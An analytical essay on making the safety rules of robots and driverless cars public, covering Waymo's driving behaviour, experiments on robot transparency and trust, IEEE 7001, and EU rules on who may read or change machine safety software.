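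People who exploit a cautious car rely on it to stop, and if it does, there is no crash to report. One apparent attack in 78 crashes therefore doesn't show that exploitation is rare. Measuring it would require counting how often people step out or cut in front of robotaxis, and in front of similar cars with human drivers on the same streets.

The reports are better evidence of how caution can endanger other people. In six of the crashes where a Waymo was hit from behind, it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In October 2025, one entered a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

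### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has responded by changing how its cars drive. David Margines, a director of product management, said in 2025 that engineers were testing more humanlike behaviour. He argued that assertive drivers are safer because others can predict them, but SFist (2025) noted that it had not seen the data behind this claim.

By December, people on the street had noticed the change. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a man named Schreiber who was on a crossing in front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed. He guessed that the company had made the programming more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, confirmed that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive". The cars also hesitated less and passed obstacles more closely, according to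 electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), and people had seen them make illegal U-turns and roll through stop signs.

Ludwick said Waymo made the change because passive cars disrupt traffic and the company could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco. This supports Millard-Ball's prediction that cautious cars would lose time in cities, but only weakly, because Ludwick did not say that people had been taking advantage of the cars, and a timid car can hold up traffic even if nobody exploits it.

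It is unclear whether the change made the streets more dangerous. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but does not link them to assertive driving. The insurance institute's study, published the following month, found that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. It counted only collisions that police would normally attend, so it left out close calls. Waymo's sensor records could show whether close calls became more common after the change.

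Schreiber learned from one encounter that the rule had changed, but not what the new rule was. He couldn't tell how far from the car a pedestrian now has to be before it moves, or whether the car makes an exception for someone with a pushchair. Publishing the rule would have let the city and its pedestrians see the new margin before the cars started using it. It might even deter drivers who exploit Waymo's cars, because a driver who knows that the car will take its turn has less reason to push in.

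### Rules that show only in rare situations

People can learn a lot, but not everything, about a car's constantly applied rules by watching it drive. Anyone with a stopwatch can time the gap a robot car leaves behind the car in front. At 20 m/s, a car with response time $\rho$ = 0.5 s, acceleration $a$ = 3 m/s² and minimum braking $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² keeps a gap of about 43 m. So does a car with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s² and $b_{\min}$ = 5.1 m/s². An observer can't tell from the gap which car reacts slowly and which has weak brakes.

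Other rules may never come up while anyone is watching. Mobileye's argument against counting test miles applies here too. If a situation arises once in a million hours of driving, someone who watches for a million hours still has a 37% chance of missing it. The company is much more likely to observe it. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months it studied. At 30 miles an hour, that is over three million hours, enough to encounter the situation about three times with the car's sensors running.

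| Rule | When it shows | What publishing it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | On every trip | The assumed response time and braking |
| Giving way to pedestrians | Many times a day | The distance at which the car can no longer stop |
| Stopping for an object on the bonnet | When somebody puts one there | What the car needs before it will move again |
| Allowing for a child hidden behind a parked car | When a child runs out | The running speed that the car allows for |
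| Swerving to avoid a crash | Very rarely | Which risks to others the car will accept |

Secrecy does almost nothing to stop people from exploiting the common rules, and for the rare ones it mostly keeps the public from learning what the car will do until after an accident. For example, parents could object to how fast a car assumes a hidden child might move, but only if they can read that number, and an adversary could do little with it.

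Someone can exploit a rare situation by creating it deliberately. Cones on bonnets, for example, were presumably rare before July 2023. A published swerving rule could save a saboteur some experiments by showing what kind of obstacle would send the car into the next lane. RSS limits the danger because it permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it won't cause another accident, so the saboteur would also have to deceive the sensors about what is in that lane. That is an argument for publishing the rule about when the car may swerve but withholding the details of how it recognises an obstacle.

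Some situations have no rule to publish. As Waymo expands to more cities, its cars keep meeting events they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A public list of the situations the rules do cover would at least let a fire chief or a school crossing guard point out a missing one.

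## Experiments on whether seeing a robot's rules builds understanding and trust

OpenMind's chief executive expects public rules to also win the trust of people who live or work near robots. Most of them can't read proofs or code, unlike the people who checked Mobileye's formula and corrected openpilot's limits. Researchers have tested a related idea by showing people what a robot is doing, or why. This usually helps people understand the robot somewhat better, but its effect on trust is less predictable, and more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it.

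### A robot with its plan on a screen

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed untrained observers a small tracked robot that wandered around a pen looking for people. Its program had six goals, or "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggered it. The robot would sleep to save its battery, call for help if its motors jammed, scan ahead while moving, check whether a warm object was a person, back away from obstacles, and otherwise roam. Its heat sensor detected people only if they kept moving, so it checked for them by moving about and flashing coloured lights, behaviour whose purpose an observer would have had trouble guessing.

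In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person for at least three minutes. About half of the observers saw only the robot. The others also saw a diagram of its drives on a screen, with the active one highlighted, but nobody explained the diagram to them.

The observers then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher in the pen was doing. A marker who didn't know which group each observer was in scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

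| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | Live, robot only | Live, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of description, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display raised accuracy by more than 80% in both experiments. Each increase was nearly one standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a large effect, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

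Even with the display, people earned only a little over half the marks. One participant with a scientific or technical background thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket. The display highlighted "Sleep" whenever the robot shut down to rest, but only one of the 23 people who saw the display in the video gave this as the reason it stopped. The wording of the question partly explains this, because the robot also paused to look around. Wortham and colleagues dropped the question from the video scores and reworded it for the live experiment. They seem to have counted it in the live scores, which would make the maximum 8 rather than the 6 they report, and the live display group's score 44% rather than 59%.

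The display also made people more confident. In the live experiment, nearly nine in ten of those who saw it said they understood the robot's objective, but many of them were at least partly wrong. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, describes further experiments in which a robot that spoke about what it was doing also improved people's accuracy. Many more video viewers said they understood the robot when it spoke, and Wortham suspects that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the experiments.

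*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) presents a 26-item questionnaire developed with 1,223 participants. The questionnaire measures perceived transparency, so someone who confidently misunderstood a robot could still rate it as highly transparent. Researchers therefore need to test what people know as well as ask whether they understand.

A display may also be less useful when a robot makes a mistake. In an online survey for *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people who learned about a robot's architecture understood its hardware better but not its software. Seeing the robot's current internal state did not help them explain its errors. A safety reviewer's job is closer to explaining errors than to describing what a robot is looking for.

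Wortham and colleagues did not measure trust. Their closest question was probably whether people would want the robot at home, but they did not report the answers. More people in the live display group said they felt happy (12, against 5 without the display) or excited (10 against 5), but these differences could be due to chance, and people can enjoy watching a robot in a pen without trusting it near a child.

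### What happened to trust in other studies

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Their analysis covers AI systems in general. The results for robots vary a lot depending on what the robot reveals and when.

Explanations seem to help most after a robot has done something unexpected. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated their trust in a robot before and after it did something that damaged that trust, and 19 of them heard an explanation. Trust fell sharply in both groups, but by the last rating it had recovered to 7.89 among those who heard the explanation and only to 6.21 among the others. In *The Journey or the Destination*, 82 people worked with a robot that left the planned route during a virtual military mission. Their trust fell if the robot gave no reason for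 the detour and stayed steady if it did.

More information does not always produce more trust. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted. The arm's movement was a weighted average of the person's command $u_h$ and the robot's own command $u_r$:

$$u=(1-\alpha)u_h+\alpha u_r$$

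The weight $\alpha$ rose as the robot became more confident in its guess. If the robot was confident but wrong, it pulled the arm towards the wrong object, and the person had to work out why. Showing or announcing the guess reduced the number of corrections people made. Adding the robot's confidence in each alternative did not consistently improve coordination or trust.

Participants' preferences depended on the task. When putting two kinds of groceries on shelves, 13 of the 25 liked the detailed visual display best, and 6 preferred a single box around the robot's best guess. When sorting recycling on a cluttered table, only 4 chose the detailed display, and 12 chose the single box. The participants came from one university campus, and the sample is too small to give precise percentages. Still, a maker that shows users everything may give them more information than they can use while the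 robot is moving.

Control over the robot may matter more than information about it. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a robot coach that used personal information, in an online study with 200 people:

| Transparency about the use of information | User control | Robot acts unprompted | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 |
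| High | No | No | 4.10 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 |

People trusted a less transparent robot that they could control more than a transparent one that they couldn't. If the effects of the study's three factors add up, control raised trust by about 0.6 points and transparency by about 0.25. The study tested only four of the eight possible combinations, so it can't rule out that the factors affect one another. Participants controlled only personal information, so the result doesn't mean that owners should be able to change a robot's braking distance. But it suggests that makers can't expect people who want a say in what a robot does to be satisfied with reading its rules.

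Some studies find no effect. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a family healthcare robot that contradicted what a person remembered. Varying the robot's transparency and sociability had no significant effect on any of five trust scales. Participants didn't rate the more transparent versions as more transparent, so the difference may have been too slight for them to notice.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.949 between trust in a robot and satisfaction with its explanations, so the two scores share about 90% of their variation. The same people gave both scores in questionnaires. Good explanations may have led them to trust the robot, but the correlation could also arise because people who liked the robot rated it highly on everything.

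Some evidence suggests that openness about how a robot works can make people's interactions with it worse. *Should robots display what they hear?* reviews two pieces of research on the same medical robot. In the first, people felt more comfortable with the robot and trusted it more when it announced its next action, such as coming closer. The second suggested that revealing the robot's real capabilities and processing might "hinder, rather than improve, interaction". A plausible reason is that people credit a robot with human abilities when it looks at them or speaks, and lose that impression when they see how it works. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment in which trust fell, and it does not show whether people had trusted the robot too much to begin with.

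### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust is justified when it matches what the robot can do. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) make this match the goal in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* and warn that overtrust can be dangerous. Charisi and colleagues similarly want transparency to give society "the right amount of trust and confidence" in AI systems. Too little trust can also be harmful, because someone who distrusts a reliable care robot may refuse help they need.

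A parent who learns that a home robot's camera software ignores everything more than half a metre above the floor should trust the robot less and keep it away from anyone who might reach over it. Researchers who measured the success of transparency by increased trust would count this as a failure, even though the parent learned what they needed to know.

An experiment could test for justified trust by including a good robot and a faulty one. For example, people who haven't seen the rules might give both robots a trust score of 5, while people who have seen them give the good robot 6 and the faulty one 3. Average trust is lower among those who saw the rules, at 4.5 instead of 5, but they can tell the robots apart. Researchers who tested only the good robot would report that publishing the rules increases trust, and those who tested only the faulty one would report that it reduces it.

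Several findings suggest that people trust machines too readily. Wortham and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people over-identified with machines "even to their own detriment", and some observers in their own study greatly overestimated what the tracked robot could do. Explanations can make this worse. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. *Here's Looking at You, Robot* reports a lab study in which people debated with a robot whether it is right to push one person off a footbridge to save others. They rated the robot as more competent when a screen showed additional information, though adding a screen doesn't by itself improve a robot's moral reasoning.

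The military experiment raises a similar concern. The result of the detour affected trust in the same way whether or not the robot explained itself, so the explanation apparently supported trust about as much after a bad result as after a good one. People weren't necessarily wrong to trust the robot after a bad result, because a sensible detour can turn out badly. But there is no sign that the explanation helped them tell good decisions from bad ones.

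It is more useful to measure what people do with the information. In *Transparency in HRI* (2021), a robot assessed people arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19. The robot's transparency changed how its errors affected trust, and participants made better-informed decisions about their health when transparency was high. A person who can see what a robot is about to do has less need to rely on its maker's assurances. *How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, an article in The Conversation, describes a similar aim of helping designers build "robots we don't need to trust".

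### Displays, rule files and the people who read them

The tracked robot's live display showed which of six drives was active at that moment, while a published rule file also covers situations that haven't happened yet, including the rare ones that matter most for safety. Someone could watch the display for five minutes without seeing what the robot does when its motors jam, but would find this in the rules in seconds. But a robot may not follow its published rules, so the display has the advantage of showing what the program is doing.

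The participants were also lay observers, so their scores are weak evidence of what an expert could find. To measure the value of expert review, researchers could plant known faults in a robot's rules and code, give some reviewers only the rules and others both, and count the faults each group found. They could also pay testers to look for attacks, which none of the trust experiments did.

The experimenters gave people the information and asked them to focus on it. Owners can choose not to read the rules, so these results don't show how many would open a rule file. Few would probably open one as long as Google DeepMind's best-scoring constitution, and even developers seem to have shown little interest in OpenMind's blockchain standard.

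The experiments described here didn't test whether owners would trust a robot more because somebody else had read its rules. Researchers could test this by telling one group of buyers that the rules are secret, a second that anyone can read them, and a third that a named engineer has read them and had two faults fixed. If the second group trusted the robot as much as the third, people would be giving the maker credit for a review that might never have happened.

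### IEEE 7001 and what different people need to know

The IEEE standard on transparency, discussed earlier in draft form, distinguishes between groups of readers. IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that it keeps the draft's five levels for each group.

In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, a robot at level 4 for users can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?", so people can find out how it would act in an emergency without having to cause one. At level 2 for accident investigators, the robot keeps a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, the commands people gave it and its movements.

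Suppose the home robot with the 50 cm rule bumps into a visitor:

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What would help them | What the published rule tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether it could happen again | A clear manual, or a robot that answers "what if" questions | That the robot should normally keep its distance |
| Safety certifier | Whether the braking program keeps the limit in every case | The specification, test evidence and perhaps the source code | Which limit to test |
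| Accident investigator | Whether the robot detected the visitor, and whether anyone had told it to come closer | The log from before and during the accident | That an instruction could have lifted the limit |

Level 1 requires a manual for users and a recording device for investigators, so publishing all of the robot's code would not meet it for either group. A robot with secret code could reach level 4 for users by answering their questions well. The script that Charisi and colleagues want regulators to be able to read would help a certifier, but an investigator couldn't learn from it what the robot saw on the day of the accident.

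Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a maker can mislead people by simply calling its robot "compliant". Winfield and colleagues say that makers should state the level for each group, and they recommend choosing the levels by assessing the ethical risks. Their invented hospital vacuum cleaner reaches level 3 for investigators, so it also logs its high-level decisions. It doesn't log the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Another of their examples, a robot teddy bear, has a manual that warns parents about trusting it too much, so the manual could be effective by lowering trust.

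The draft requires the information to be honest, which is hard to guarantee when a robot explains itself. A fluent answer, like the one OpenMind's robot dog gave about smelling obstacles, may not give the real cause. Winfield and colleagues report that the standard's drafters disagreed about whether explanations were desirable, because a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors. A raw log avoids some of these errors, but few users could understand one.

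Logs also raise a privacy problem that rules don't. A home robot's record of an accident may show the family and include what they said. The maker can print the distance limit in a public manual and still have good reason to show the log only to the investigator.

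## European law on who may see a machine's safety software

From 20 January 2027, European law will require a form of restricted disclosure for the safety software in many robots. Restricted disclosure means showing information only to certain people, as when a maker shows its robot's log only to an accident investigator. The requirement is in the Machinery Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023). This regulation replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

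The Regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots. It excludes cars that need EU type approval, aircraft and most household appliances, so it doesn't cover driverless taxis and probably doesn't cover robot vacuum cleaners. Home humanoids are harder to classify because they aren't obviously appliances.

### Who may read the code

The EU Machinery Regulation requires a maker to compile technical documentation before selling a machine and to keep it for at least ten years. This documentation can include the source code or "programming logic" of the safety-related software. The maker must provide the code if a national authority gives reasons for requesting it and needs it to check that the machine meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements. The same duty applies to "partly completed machinery", which usually includes a robot arm sold without a tool or a set task.

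The access rule covers only safety-related software. If a maker relied on a robot constitution to meet the safety requirements, an authority could presumably ask to see it. If the maker relied on a separate braking program and treated the constitution as an extra, the authority would have a weaker claim to see the constitution.

For some machines, a notified body (a testing organisation approved by a member state) also has to examine the design. This requirement applies to safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour, but not to software that cannot learn, such as a simple filter on speed commands. It is less clear whether it applies to a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The maker chooses the notified body and sends it the technical documentation. But the Regulation mentions access to source code only in connection with requests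 from national authorities, so a notified body may have to negotiate to see the code.

| Material | Who can see it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The user | None, and digital instructions must stay online for at least ten years |
| Declaration that the machine complies | The user | None |
| Source code or programming logic | A national authority | A reasoned request, and a need for the code to check compliance |
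| Notified body's evaluation report | The maker and the authorities that supervise the notified body | Anyone else needs the maker's agreement |
| Log of interventions and software versions | A national authority | A reasoned request |

This law therefore gives the public no right to see the code. The maker must, however, tell users about the risks that remain despite the safety measures and, where applicable, design the machine so that users can test its safety functions. Some machines with varying levels of autonomy must also report to their operators what they are about to do and why.

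### Who may change it

The restrictions on changing the software are much broader. The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Earlier safety standards for industrial robots did not explicitly cover such attacks.

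The European Parliament and Council don't prescribe a method for protecting safety software. A digital signature would be an obvious choice and would not require the maker to keep the code secret.

The maker sets the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. After that, neither the operator nor the machine may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a factory robot had the 50 cm rule, an operator could normally increase the distance to 1 m but not reduce it to 5 cm. A command like the one that switches off the Create 3's speed limit would be hard to justify on a machine covered by the Regulation if using it could hurt someone.

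A factory that modifies a robot's hardware or software in a way its maker didn't plan may take on the maker's legal duties. If the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the robot then needs significant new protection, the factory must assess the modified robot before putting it into service. Open-source safety code would remain legal to read and copy, but a factory that installed its own version could become responsible for showing that the robot still complied with the law.

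The Regulation lets a few people read the safety software and restricts changes to it by anyone, including the maker. The maker can still update its own software, but its risk assessment must cover the updates it foresees. If a notified body has approved the design, the maker must also tell that body about any change that may affect compliance.

### How long the records last

The machine must collect evidence whenever anyone intervenes in its software or changes its configuration, with or without permission. It must also be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. An owner could use this to check whether the robot has the latest version. But a tampered program might report the wrong version, and the Regulation doesn't require the maker to publish a digest for comparison.

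The log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years from each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying autonomy must also record data about their safety decisions, and the maker must make that data available for one year.

These periods are short for a robot that may work for 20 years. Suppose a factory buys one in March 2027 and installs a software update in June 2028. The log of that update can be deleted in June 2033, even if the robot is still running the same version. The maker can discard the technical documentation, including the source code, in March 2037, when the robot may have ten years of work left. If an injured worker's complaint takes 13 months to reach an authority, the record of the robot's decisions may already be gone.

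The Regulation also limits the use of these records to showing an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. An injured worker has no right to them under the Regulation, although a court might order the maker to produce them under other laws.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied in full to some robots whose safety functions use AI. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list in the Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products on that list.

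The Omnibus amended three articles of the Machinery Regulation, on general safety requirements, technical standards and the European Commission's powers. It did not change the duties to provide source code, protect software and keep logs. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

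The move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation may make it slightly easier for an authority to see a robot's code. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities can get source code only after they have tried testing and documents and found them insufficient. The Machinery Regulation requires a reasoned request and a need for the code, but does not expressly require the authority to try everything else first.

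Source code is less informative when the safety function is a trained network, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on its training. Article 74 of the AI Act also gives authorities access to training data, but that article is not on the list of provisions the Commission must carry over to machinery. The Machinery Regulation already requires, where appropriate, a description of the data and testing behind autonomous machines. An authority could learn from a description that the maker had tested the robot with children, for example, but could not check whether the data included pictures of children crawling.

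### Reports of exploited flaws

Another law requires makers to disclose certain flaws without waiting for a request. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers the cybersecurity of most products that contain software and connect to other devices. It includes many robots but not type-approved cars. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report it in three stages:

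1. Within 24 hours, the maker sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with what it knows about the flaw and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of having a repair or another way to reduce the risk, it sends a final report.

The reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. These duties also apply to products already on the market, such as a robot sold in 2020.

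But a maker only has to report a flaw once it learns that somebody has exploited it. If researchers find a way to take over a robot and tell its maker privately, the maker doesn't have to report it. ABB might not have had to report the flaws in its controllers, for example, because it knew of no attacks.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and covers more of these cases. Makers will have to repair flaws without delay, have a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and publish information about flaws they have fixed.

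The Act allows a national team to delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, because a database of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an intruder.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

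### Safety standards that people have to buy

The Machinery Regulation sets general requirements and leaves most of the numbers to technical standards. For industrial robots, many of the detailed rules are in ISO 10218:2025, which has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its national members sell the standard and claim copyright in it. Research papers give the formula for separation distance, but people normally have to buy the standard to read its exact conditions and exceptions.

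Makers don't have to follow such standards, but they have a strong legal incentive to do so. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as "harmonised", a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had this status under the old machinery directive. If the Official Journal lists the 2025 edition under the new Regulation, that edition will have a similar legal effect.

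In 2018, the non-profit organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. According to *Is it really all about the money*, a scholarly article on the case, the Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, the European body that held the copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

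On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice set aside the earlier judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024). The Court did not order the Commission to put every standard online, or rule on whether the standards could be protected by copyright.

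Both sides claimed support from the judgment. Danish Standards welcomed the Court's decision not to exclude standards from copyright in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), the applicants' lawyers said the European standards system would need "a full reset", because national bodies could no longer sell documents that the Commission had to give away. These bodies use sales to help pay for writing and maintaining standards. But the Court's reasoning doesn't depend on who pays, and governments could fund the work in other ways.

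According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the Commission read the judgment broadly, as requiring free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international ones. In September 2024 the Commission decided to grant access to standards belonging to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Both organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists their complaints, including that the Commission had not consulted them and had not separately assessed the public interest in international standards.

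A second judgment, on 21 April 2026, went further. A Dutch foundation wanted the authorities to enforce emission limits for filter cigarettes, and the EU directive that sets those limits refers to ISO measurement methods. According to a summary by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, the Court ruled that individuals must have free and effective access to standards that a directive refers to in this way. Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would be responsible for the costs. CEN and the European electrical standards body CENELEC (2026) stress that the Court again left copyright untouched.

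The EU has not settled how this will work in the long term. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the case law complicates the publication of standards. KAN, a German body that represents workplace-safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission planned to propose new rules at the end of the third quarter of 2026. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, asks in *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* for "controlled read-only access" in every EU language, which would allow public inspection without open source.

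Free access would probably help the public more than attackers. Someone planning an attack on a factory can already afford the standard, while a worker or small workshop may not buy it just to check one distance. But the judgments cover only documents with legal effects, so a worker can learn how to calculate the required separation but not which stopping time the maker used or what the code does.

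### The case for publishing more

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving wanted people to see more than general standards. In June 2017, it published 20 non-binding rules. Under rule 12, the public is entitled to adequate information about new technologies and their use. Guidelines for using and programming automated vehicles should be as transparent as possible, and both the public and experts from an independent body should review them.

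This argument is strong in the case of cars, because they endanger people who never agreed to use them. The commission's rule 9 says that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by age or sex. Watching traffic wouldn't reveal whether a maker had adopted this rule, but a published guideline would, and an independent expert could then look for the rule in the program.

Rule 12 calls for publishing guidelines, not code. A maker of factory robots could likewise publish its separation limits, the walking speed it assumes and who may suspend the limits. Workers could object to a number before the robots arrived, and the expert could check the details the maker kept private.

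Security is one good reason for makers to restrict access to details such as the sensor positions around a guarded machine, and to old code that they have never published and are still testing.

The second reason is competition. A program that lets a robot work quickly beside people may have taken years to develop, and a rival who could read it would avoid much of that work. The Machinery Regulation reflects this concern by limiting access to cases of need and requiring detailed plans of components only when they are essential for checking safety. Leaving the code with the maker until somebody asks for it also avoids creating a single government archive of every robot company's safety programs, which would attract thieves.

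Neither reason justifies keeping everything private. A competitor can buy a robot and measure how far from a person it stops, so that distance is a poor trade secret. A maker could agree to publish the notified body's report with the sensitive parts removed. Restricting disclosure makes most sense for details that outsiders can't easily discover and that would help an attacker or a rival more than they would help someone standing beside the robot.

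### Whether authorities will look

Restricted disclosure protects people only if somebody with access uses it. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, already lets national authorities buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. It also requires member states to give these authorities enough competent staff, though it doesn't specify how many.

There are reasons to doubt that the authorities will often read robot code. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission sees a lack of product conformity and a need to improve the authorities' checks. This is about products in general, so it is weak evidence about robots. But checking robot software takes rarer skills than checking a plug or a warning label, and an engineer with those skills could probably earn more at a robot company.

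Reviewing the code is also slow. If a careful reviewer reads 150 lines an hour, a safety program of 10,000 lines takes about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks, before any testing. According to the Regulation's preamble, about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, so an authority can't cover the market by examining a few large makers.

Something must also prompt an authority to ask for the code. Usually this would be an accident or a complaint. A maker must also tell the authorities when it has reason to believe that its machine breaks the rules and endangers people. A report of an exploited flaw could also prompt a request, if the cybersecurity team passes it to the office that checks machines. These help little with a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet, because an authority that suspects nothing will have trouble explaining why it needs the code.

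The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why outside testing still matters. Authorities had approved the cars, and the first strong evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who measured exhaust on the road without reading the engine software. Their results gave regulators a reason to question the company. Robot testers could similarly measure whether an arm keeps its published distance, and an authority could use a failed test to justify asking for the code.

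Authorities could make their own work easier to judge, without revealing any company's secrets, by publishing how many times a year they ask for safety code, how long each review takes and how many faults they find. If the number of requests stayed at zero, the public would know that the right to see the code was not protecting anyone.
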